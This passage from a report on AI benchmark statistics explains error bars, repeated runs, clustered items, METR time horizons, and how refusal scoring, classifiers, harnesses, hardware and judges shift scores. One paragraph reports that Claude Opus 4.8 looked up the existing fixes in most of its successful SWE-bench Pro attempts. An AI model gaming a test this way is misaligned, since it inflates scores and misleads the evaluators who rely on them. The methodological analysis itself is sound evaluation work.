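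The two papers agree that the textbook interval works for tests with thousands of independent items, and that developers should publish error bars. They disagree about what evaluators should do by default. Bowyer and colleagues argue that it is hard to know beforehand how many items are enough, because this depends heavily on context. They add that the better methods are just as easy to apply and work as well on large tests.

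This argument is convincing for capability tests, which often have a few dozen items and may produce scores near 0% or 100%. If a model answers 57 of 60 questions correctly, the textbook interval runs from 89.5% to 100.5%, while the Wilson interval runs from 86.3% to 98.3%. Some readers would conclude from the textbook interval that the model might be perfect, even though it got three questions wrong.

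Miller's approach has the advantage of working for partial credit, where the binomial formulas do not apply. If $s_i$ is the mark on item $i$ and $\bar s$ the average mark, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - \bar s)^2}$$

Partial-credit scores usually vary less than right-or-wrong scores with the same average, so a developer who uses $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ as their variance will publish an interval that is too wide. Miller found this mistake in the report on Meta's Llama 3 models. The formula still depends on the normal approximation. For partial credit on small tests, Arawjo recommends computing the interval on a log-odds scale, which keeps both ends between 0 and 1.

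These formulas are valid only if the marks are independent. Marks are not independent when items come in related groups or the score averages several runs, so both cases need a different standard error.

### How the number of items determines the width

An interval's *half-width* is the distance from its centre to either end. At a score of 50%, where the uncertainty is largest, the half-widths of the 95% intervals are:

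| Items | Textbook | Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.0 points | 26.3 points |
| 20 | 21.9 | 20.1 |
| 30 | 17.9 | 16.8 |
| 60 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| 108 | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| 322 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The rows for 60, 108 and 322 items match the sizes of the tacit knowledge test, ProtocolQA Open-Ended and the virology test in OpenAI's reports. On the tacit knowledge test, a score of 50% from a single run would be compatible with a generalized accuracy from 38% to 62%.

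The half-width shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many items. Scores further from 50% have narrower intervals. At 80%, the textbook half-width is 20% smaller than in the table.

An evaluator planning a test can calculate how many items it needs for a given error bar. According to Anglin, if the true accuracy is 70%, a test needs 320 items for a half-width of at most 5 points and 1,288 items for 2.5 points. If the true accuracy is 90%, 145 items are enough for 5 points. Few of the biological and hacking tests in the previous section are that long.

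### Why a plotted standard error is not a 95% interval

Many charts of benchmark results have error bars that extend one standard error to either side of the score. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time, while readers tend to treat it as almost certain. Roughly doubling the bar's length gives a 95% interval. For a score of 47 out of 108, one standard error to either side gives 39% to 48%, while the textbook 95% interval is 34% to 53%.

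Even 68% is too high for a very small test. If a model with a true pass probability of 20% makes ten attempts, a bar of one standard error contains the true value only when the model succeeds two or three times, which happens 50% of the time.

Doubling the bar also doesn't fix the other problems of the textbook formula. After 0 successes on 10 items, the standard error is zero, so the doubled bar is too. A reader who has the number of successes and the number of items should compute the Wilson interval instead.

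Many developers do not state what their error bars mean. Arawjo's examples include Scale AI, which publishes scores with an unexplained plus-or-minus figure, and Anthropic, which described some bars as the result of "bootstrap sampling within problems" without giving a confidence level. The phrase suggests that Anthropic resampled only the attempts at each problem. If so, the bars leave out the variation that comes from the choice of problems. METR was the only organisation Arawjo found that plotted clearly labelled 95% intervals.

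If an error bar has no label, a reader can sometimes work out what it represents from the number of items. Suppose a developer publishes 50% ± 5 points for a single run of a 100-item test marked right or wrong. The standard error of that score is 5 points and the 95% half-width is almost 10, so the bar is probably one standard error.

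## What repeated runs can and cannot reduce

Averaging ten runs of a test, as SecureBio does, cancels out much of the random variation between attempts at the same item. But all ten runs use the same items, so averaging doesn't correct a score that is high because those items happen to suit the model.

### Two parts of the variance

Suppose an evaluator draws $n$ items at random from a large pool and the model attempts each one $R$ times. The probability $p_i$ that the model passes item $i$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$ across the pool, and $\sigma_b^2$ is called the *between-item variance*. The within-item variance $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the pool.

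Let $\hat p_i$ be the share of the $R$ attempts at item $i$ that succeed. It can differ from $\mu$ because the item is easier or harder than average, which contributes a variance of $\sigma_b^2$. It can also differ because the model was lucky or unlucky on that item. Averaging $R$ independent attempts divides the variance of this luck by $R$, which leaves $\sigma_w^2/R$. The two contributions simply add up, because the luck averages out to zero on every item, easy or hard. The score is the average of $n$ such shares, so its variance is

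$$\text{Var(score)} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nR}$$

More items shrink both terms, but more runs shrink only the second.

When each answer is marked right or wrong, $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$, so with a single run the formula gives the textbook variance, $\mu(1-\mu)/n$.

In the twenty-item test with pass probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the between-item variance is 0.1725 and the within-item variance is 0.075. The table shows the standard error of the score in percentage points, both for an evaluator who wants to know how the model would do on new items of the same kind and for one who cares only about the items in the test:

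| Attempts | New items | Same items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 20 items | 11.1 | 6.1 |
| 2 runs of 20 items | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| 5 runs of 20 items | 9.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 runs of 20 items | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 runs of 20 items | 9.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 run of 200 items | 3.5 | 1.9 |

Ten runs of a 20-item test and one run of a 200-item test both take 200 attempts. They estimate a model's average score on the tested items equally precisely, but the longer test is almost three times as precise for estimating its score on new items.

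Most of the possible reduction in variance comes from the first few runs. Two runs achieve half of the reduction that unlimited runs could, five achieve 80% and ten achieve 90%, because $R$ runs achieve a share of $1 - 1/R$.

The maximum size of that reduction depends on the items. In Miller's example, the items' pass probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The between-item variance is then 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6, so four runs per item remove half of the variance and unlimited runs would remove two thirds.

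Lowering the temperature can increase the variance that repeated runs cannot reduce. On a true-or-false test with the same even spread of pass probabilities, greedy decoding turns every probability above one half into 1 and every one below it into 0. This removes the within-item variance but triples the between-item variance to 1/4. The total is the same as for one run at temperature 1, but further runs can no longer reduce it. For models that answer without reasoning first, Miller recommends using the probability the model gives to the correct answer as the score, which removes the within-item variance without changing the model's behaviour. This doesn't work for models that reason at length before they answer.

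### Why one score can have two error bars

When an evaluator measures a model's benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so only the second term of the formula counts. Both terms count for generalized accuracy, which covers new questions of the same kind. If SecureBio's margin of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5 on the virology test is one standard error from ten runs, the standard error for generalized accuracy would be about 2.6 points.

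*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) explains how to estimate both. It compares three methods using 22 models' results on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages).

The simplest method uses the textbook standard error, which includes the differences between easy and hard items. Rerunning the same test does not change those differences, so the interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy.

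What NIST calls a *regression-free* method uses several attempts per item. For benchmark accuracy, an evaluator can estimate the within-item variance directly from the success rates:

$$\hat\sigma_w^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{R}{R-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i), \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_w^2}{nR}}$$

The factor $R/(R-1)$ corrects the variance estimate, because a few attempts understate how much an item's mark varies. The formula is undefined at $R = 1$, because one mark per item gives no information about whether the mark would change on another attempt. Computing an error bar for benchmark accuracy from a single run therefore requires an estimate of the within-item variance from another source.

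For generalized accuracy, the evaluator can put the item averages $\hat p_i$ into the partial-credit formula from the previous section, because the spread of these averages already includes both kinds of variance in the right proportion.

On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that the methods gave similar scores but error bars of different widths. For benchmark accuracy, the simple method's error bars were much wider than the regression-free method's. For generalized accuracy, the simple method's were the widest, followed by the regression-free method's and then those of a third method, the mixed model.

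### What mixed models add

A *generalized linear mixed model* describes every mark in the data at once. In its simplest form, the probability $p_{ij}$ that model $j$ passes item $i$ depends on the model's ability $a_j$ and the item's difficulty $d_i$:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - d_i, \qquad d_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma_d^2)$$

A model with an ability of 1 passes an item of average difficulty 73% of the time and an item with a difficulty of 2 27% of the time. The method is called mixed because each ability is a fixed unknown number and the difficulties are random draws from a population. Generalized accuracy is the pass probability averaged over that whole population, including items nobody has written.

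Besides narrowing the intervals, this estimates each item's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. NIST suggests that models and people may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong.

Mixed models also separate the two kinds of variance. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and the other with questions about whether logical arguments are valid. Results on a single table problem were more consistent than on a single logic problem, but the table problems differed more from one another. A test's average score largely fixes the sum of the two variances, so when one is smaller, the other is usually larger. Repeated runs would therefore steady the logic score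 more than the table score.

The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The simple form above assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve and that an item hard for one model is equally hard, on the log-odds scale, for all the others. Refusals can violate the second assumption, because a model that refuses a biology question fails for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. NIST points out that there are some ways to check a mixed model's assumptions. But an auditor who reruns one model on 60 items has much less data for these checks than NIST had with 22 models, so the regression-free calculation is safer in that case.

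### Treating every attempt as independent

Ten runs of a 40-item test produce 400 marks, but the number of items in the textbook standard error formula should still be 40. For example, in a joint test of OpenAI's o1 by the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the US institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, a public test. It took the standard deviation across the 40 task averages, not the 400 attempts, and reported 34.5% ± 7.1%.

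Three different standard errors are possible for these data:

| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Across the 40 task averages, for new challenges | 7.1 points |
| From the variation within each task, for the same 40 challenges | less than 1 point |
| All 400 attempts pooled as if independent | 2.4 points |

The pooled figure is wrong for both purposes. A single run would have had a standard error of about 7.5 points for new challenges, so ten times as many attempts reduced the error by less than half a point. Most of the repeated attempts added no new information, because o1 never solved 22 of the challenges and solved about a dozen every time.

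Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this error on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. They ran 16 models five times on each problem with each of two prompts, and the site's own checker marked the programs. With one of the prompts, GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%. Pooling its 495 attempts gives a 95% interval 8.6 points wide, but the correct interval is 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 points wide for the same 99 problems. Across models, the pooled interval was typically too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for new problems and too wide by a factor of 1.96 for the same 99.

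A quantity called the *intraclass correlation* predicts the first of these errors. It is the share of the variance that lies between items:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Pooling $R$ attempts per item understates the variance for new items by a factor of $1 + (R-1)\rho$, the *design effect*. The median correlation $\rho$ in the study was 0.74, which gives a design effect of about 4 for five runs. The correct interval is therefore about twice as wide as the pooled one, and the 495 attempts give about as much information as 124 independent ones.

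In simulations based on three of the models, the pooled 95% intervals contained the true accuracy on new problems only 60% to 72% of the time, but they almost always contained the accuracy on the fixed set. Intervals from a *two-level bootstrap*, which resamples the problems and then the runs within each problem, contained the true accuracy on new problems 95% to 96% of the time. This method counts part of the random variation between runs twice, but that widened the intervals by less than 5%.

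### The limit on what repetition can buy

Even unlimited runs leave $\sigma_b^2/n$ in place. The largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance for new items is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} = 1 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}$$

Zhou and colleagues call this the *variance ceiling*. Its median across models was 1.34, and its highest value was 1.71, for Gemini 3 Flash. An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so repetition could narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. The ceiling was low because, on average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, on all five attempts at about 80% of the problems.

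The 23% applies only to that benchmark, at a temperature of 0.3. Zhou and colleagues expect a higher ceiling for tests with more items of middling difficulty, and they did not test other temperatures. Other examples give an idea of the range:

| Test | Ceiling | Most that repetition can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 on Cybench | about 1.1 | about 6% |
| Programming problems, median model | 1.34 | 14% |
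| Programming problems, highest | 1.71 | 23% |
| DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified | about 2.0 | about 29% |
| Miller's test with evenly spread pass probabilities | 3.0 | 42% |

The SWE-bench value is a rough estimate, calculated from the spread between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. Long agent tasks may well have higher ceilings than short programming problems, because an attempt can go wrong at more points.

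If an evaluator can pay either for new items or for more attempts, the best number of runs depends on their prices. Let $c_p$ be the cost of a new item and $c_g$ the cost of one attempt. The total cost is then $n(c_p + Rc_g)$, and for a fixed budget the variance is smallest at

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

If items cost nothing, the best plan is to run as many as possible once each. The more expensive items are, the more runs of each are justified. With the typical variances in the study, five runs are best when an item costs as much as about 88 attempts. For a long hacking task, where an item might cost only as much as ten attempts, the best number is below two with the same variances. An evaluator's cost estimate does not have to be exact. Staying with five runs makes the interval only 1.3% wider than it could be if items are ten times as expensive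 as assumed, and 9% wider if they cost a tenth as much.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat a test is to learn the two variances, and they recommend a pilot of two or three runs. Such a pilot gives only a rough estimate. With two runs on half the problems, the estimated ceiling differed from the value for the other half by at least 0.25 on average, which is large given that the median ceiling is only 0.34 above 1.

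An auditor who reruns a developer's published test is in a different position. The auditor cannot add items without changing the test, and needs only benchmark accuracy, for which there is no ceiling. The number of runs needed for a standard error of $s$ is

$$R = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n\,s^2}$$

GPT-4.1 had a within-item variance of about 0.055 on the programming problems. At that variance, reaching a standard error of 1 point takes about 9 runs on a 60-item test, the length of OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, but only 2 runs on 322 items. At DeepSWE-preview's variance of about 0.11, the 60-item test would take 19 runs. Extra runs are thus very useful for checking whether a published score is reproducible, but much less useful for finding out how capable the model is on similar problems.

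### Items that come in groups

The variance formula assumes independently drawn items. The 156 questions in OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench violate this assumption because they come from 52 laboratory protocols, with three questions each. A model's scores on questions from the same protocol are probably correlated, like its scores on repeated attempts at one item, so the same design effect applies, with the group size in place of the number of runs. If the correlation is 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 2 \times 0.3 = 1.6$, and the 156 questions give about as much precision as 98 independent ones.

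OpenAI has not published the correlation, so 0.3 is an assumption. The table shows how much depends on it for a single run with a score of 50%:

| Correlation within a protocol | Equivalent independent questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 156 | 4.0 points |
| 0.1 | 130 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 98 | 5.1 |
| 0.6 | 71 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 52 | 6.9 |

Running the test several times does not remove this loss. If anything, the three questions' average scores are more strongly correlated than their scores from a single run, because averaging reduces random variation that the questions do not share.

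Someone who has the individual marks doesn't need to guess the correlation. Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*. To compute it, the evaluator subtracts the test's average mark from every mark and adds up the results within each group $c$, which gives a group total $D_c$:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

Suppose the average mark is 0.5. If the model gets all three questions on a protocol right, or all three wrong, the deviations from that average total 1.5 or −1.5, and the protocol adds the square, 2.25, to the sum. A protocol with mixed results adds only 0.25. If the marks were independent, about a quarter of the protocols would have uniform results, and the formula would give the ordinary standard error of 4.0 points. A larger share of uniform protocols makes the standard error larger.

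The correction can be large. Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three public tests:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered standard error compared with the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages of text | 3.05 times as large |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in several languages | 1.88 times |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages of text | 1.10 times |

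For DROP, this means that 9,622 questions are worth only about 1,030 independent ones.

Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of groups. In simulations of small tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave intervals with the right coverage. In the extreme case where all the questions belong to one group, the deviations from the average cancel out exactly and the formula gives a standard error of zero. This would happen with OpenAI's SHP2 test, in which every item is a variant of the same protein. For small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model in which each group has its own pass probability and these probabilities vary around the AI model's overall accuracy.

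### METR's time horizons

METR has to deal with families of tasks, individual tasks and repeated attempts all at once. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* expresses ability as a length of time. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

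$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs for the task, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply the curve falls.

METR (2026) reports data on about 230 tasks, typically with eight attempts at each. The tasks come from about 80 families of similar tasks, with up to 20 tasks per family. To stop large families from dominating, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family with one task.

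For the error bars, METR uses a bootstrap with three levels:

1. It resamples the families.
2. Within each drawn family it resamples the tasks.
3. Within each drawn task it resamples the attempts.

METR refits the curve to each resampled dataset and takes the middle 95% of the resulting time horizons as the interval. If METR resampled only the attempts, the interval would describe how the model does on these particular tasks and would be much too narrow for a general claim about tasks of a given length.

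The intervals are still wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR staff member in March, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. None of METR's tasks at the time took a human more than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is longer than any task in the data. The suite had few long tasks, so when a resample leaves out the ones the model failed, there is little data left to determine where its success rate drops.

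Extra attempts would not help much. Six to eight attempts per task achieve roughly 83% to 88% of the variance reduction that unlimited attempts could. METR reports that, of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Adding tasks did help. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

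A few tasks can still change the result greatly. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the estimate fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a group of five tasks on which the model did very well. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

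The bootstrap interval leaves out uncertainty in the human times. It treats them as exact, but METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. The estimated time horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Other reasonable curves that METR tried lowered the 50% time horizon of recent models by up to 35%, though the results usually stayed within the published interval. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks got hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, although METR's formula assumes a steady increase.

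When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It published a new assessment in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

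## Differences between tests that are not noise

Adding runs or items does not remove the difference between two parties' scores if they measured different things. If one set-up gives scores ten points higher on average than another, the gap settles at ten points as both parties add runs, and their shrinking error bars make it easier to mistake for a change in the model.

### How a test counts refusals

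GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model from March 2026, refused some questions on the 60-question tacit knowledge test and answered others with *safe completions*, which leave out the sensitive part. OpenAI reports a score of 65% without adjustment and 83.8% if all the refusals and safe completions count as correct. The 18.8-point gap is three times the 6.2-point standard error of a single run at 65%.

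The test's 80% threshold lies between the two scores, so whether the model falls above or below it depends on the scoring rule. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reports the same split for two older models, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.3-Codex. If refused questions earned no marks in the 65%, leaving them out of the average, as SecureBio does, would give GPT-5.4 Thinking about 80.0%, almost exactly the threshold.

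Counting refusals as wrong measures what a user gets if they give up after the first refusal. Counting them as correct sets an upper limit on what the model knows, because it would probably have got some of those questions wrong. Leaving them out assumes the model would do as well on the refused questions as on the others, which an evaluator can check only with a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

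Comparing scores calculated under different rules can suggest progress that never happened. In OpenAI's July chart of this test, GPT-5.4 Thinking looks weak because its score isn't adjusted for refusals, as a note in the text explains. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 84.1% with the adjustment, which is 19 points above GPT-5.4 Thinking's unadjusted score but only 0.3 points above its adjusted one.

The number of attempts allowed per item also affects the score. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

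### Blocked prompts and substitute models

A refusal can also come from software outside the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, *classifiers* (programs that sort text into categories) screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI development. A flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Through the API, the user got a refusal unless they had turned on a fallback to Opus 4.8.

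*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports how this affected outside tests. The company Vals AI scored the model in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. With the fallback to Opus 4.8, the model scored 93.18%, second on Vals AI's list. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. If both figures come from the same attempts, Opus 4.8 supplied about two of every five correct answers in the higher score. The choice hardly affected Vals AI's overall index (75.14% and 74.92%), so someone who read only the index would not have noticed the problem.

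The substitution was also easy to miss. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators separated the results and found a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 had stepped in. That difference does not measure the effect of the fallback, because the flagged tasks may have been harder.

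A model's terms of access can prevent a test. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let the company keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

SecureBio had very different access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI switched off the model's biological content filters, and SecureBio tested both the launch candidate, which could still refuse because of its training, and a "railfree" variant trained without refusals. On ReproBAIT, where agents rebuild published biological AI tools, the launch candidate recovered 82% of the tools' performance and the railfree variant 85%. The difference was much larger on a test about the screening of DNA orders, where the launch candidate refused outright and the railfree variant set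 a new record.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* argues that neither a test with classifiers nor one without them settles how capable a model is. A score without classifiers describes a version that the public cannot use, and a score with them can change whenever the developer adjusts them. For a dangerous capability test, though, the score without safeguards is more useful because it shows what would be at stake if the safeguards failed. Outsiders cannot reproduce that score through the public API, no matter how many times they run the test.

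### Harness and reasoning effort

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long.

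| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reported jump from 63% to nearly 100% compares the best result in each column. At equal effort, the adapter added between 36 and 81 points. Across effort levels, scores varied by 45 points in the standard harness but by only 3 with the adapter, so an evaluator can't correct for a different harness by adding a fixed number of points. At maximum effort, the adapter run also cost less, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 for the standard run.

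OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing two harness settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

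OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the same settings as its products. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it is the same for every company's models and a truly general AI should solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both results. Each is a fair measurement, but comparing them with each other is misleading. OpenAI's launch page sets Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the second figure came from the standard harness. With both models in the standard harness, the gap shrinks from 92 points to 55.

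A model does not always score best with its developer's own harness. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks. On version 2.1, Snorkel AI lists Gemini 3 Pro at 73.9% with Terminus 2, the test's own harness, and at 65.8% with Google's Gemini CLI. Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher with Anthropic's harness (68.9%) than with Terminus 2 (66.1%).

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much the pairing of model and harness affects scores on version 2.0 of the test, using 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six harnesses. The part of a score that depends on how well the model suits the harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published error bars, which reflect only variation between reruns of the same tasks, clearly separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When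 the harness effect was included, no pair was clearly separated.

The tools in a harness can also change a score. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing repair in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. When Cursor blocked the code's change history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the company had little to gain from publishing the result.

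### Memory and time limits

Agents run programs while they work on a task, so the computer they use can affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment that changed only the computing resources and kept the model, harness and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks the same.

Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system enforced these amounts strictly and stopped any task that exceeded its allocation, even for a moment. The official leaderboard's system tolerated short peaks. Anthropic noticed that its scores did not match the leaderboard's and tested six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all:

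| Resources | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as recommended | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

As resources rose to three times the recommended amount, errors fell but the score barely changed, because most of the stopped attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the extra memory made new solutions possible. In one task, some models start by installing a large set of statistics software and run out of memory under the strict limits, while others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

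In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt a model's lead of less than 3 points until they know the set-ups match. It also suspects that pass rates vary with the time of day, because the service responds more slowly when it is busy, but it has not measured this. Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0.

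### Snapshots, hosting providers and test versions

Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and each saved version is a *snapshot*. OpenAI's cards compare new models with recent snapshots of older ones, and OpenAI warns that the older models' scores "may vary slightly" from those it first published, without saying by how much. On the Astra launch page, OpenAI also says that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat differs slightly from the one in the API. An auditor can partly guard against such differences by recording the exact model identifier and date, and by retesting an older model they have already scored. If that model's score has changed too, the cause may be the service or the harness.

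The name of an open-weight model identifies its weights, but each hosting provider chooses the inference engine, number format and default settings. Verma's comparison of five engines, described earlier, gives an idea of the possible effect, although it did not compare commercial hosts. An auditor can check a host by running a sample of the items on their own hardware with the published weights.

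Tests also change between versions. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 for version 2.1. Some had broken because outside software had changed, while others had unsuitable resource limits or unclear instructions. Snorkel AI compared 14 pairs of model and harness on the two versions, and most scored higher on the new one. The largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

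### Graders and prompt wording

When an AI model grades the answers, the score depends partly on which model does the grading. Messing had three models judge the safety of 141 answers from the AILuminate test, using several wordings of the grading instructions. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Another 29.1% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers or reacting differently to the wording. The wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%.

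If an evaluator uses $N$ items and $M$ judges, a simplified form of the variance is

$$\text{Var(score)} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{items}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{judges}}^2}{M}$$

More items shrink only the first term. An evaluator who uses one judge and computes the ordinary error bar leaves out the second term, and the longer the test, the more misleading the error bar becomes. Suppose that the true score is 50% and that switching judges changes scores with a standard deviation of 3 points:

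| Items | Ordinary standard error | Standard error including the judge | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 5.8 points | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 25% |

Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers is better. Intervals from a single judge and prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 votes per model, but only 78% coverage with 2,000. Averaging over three judges and five prompts kept coverage at 95% or more.

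This problem affects tests with written answers, such as TroubleshootingBench, if a model grades them, but not the virology test, where a program can compare the selected statements with the answer key. Prompts can still matter on such tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, four versions of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off before the model had chosen one. Messing excluded this version because counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

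### Reporting the best of several configurations

A developer who tries several prompts, harnesses or effort levels and publishes the highest score adds a bias of its own. Even if all the configurations are equally good, one of them will have been luckier than the rest. With $K$ configurations, independent noise and a standard error of $\sigma$, the best score is too high on average by

$$E[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)] \cdot \sigma$$

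where each $Z$ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the earlier twenty-item test, the average of five runs had a standard error of 2.7 points on the same items. With that value:

| Configurations tried | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 4.2 |
| 27 | 5.4 |

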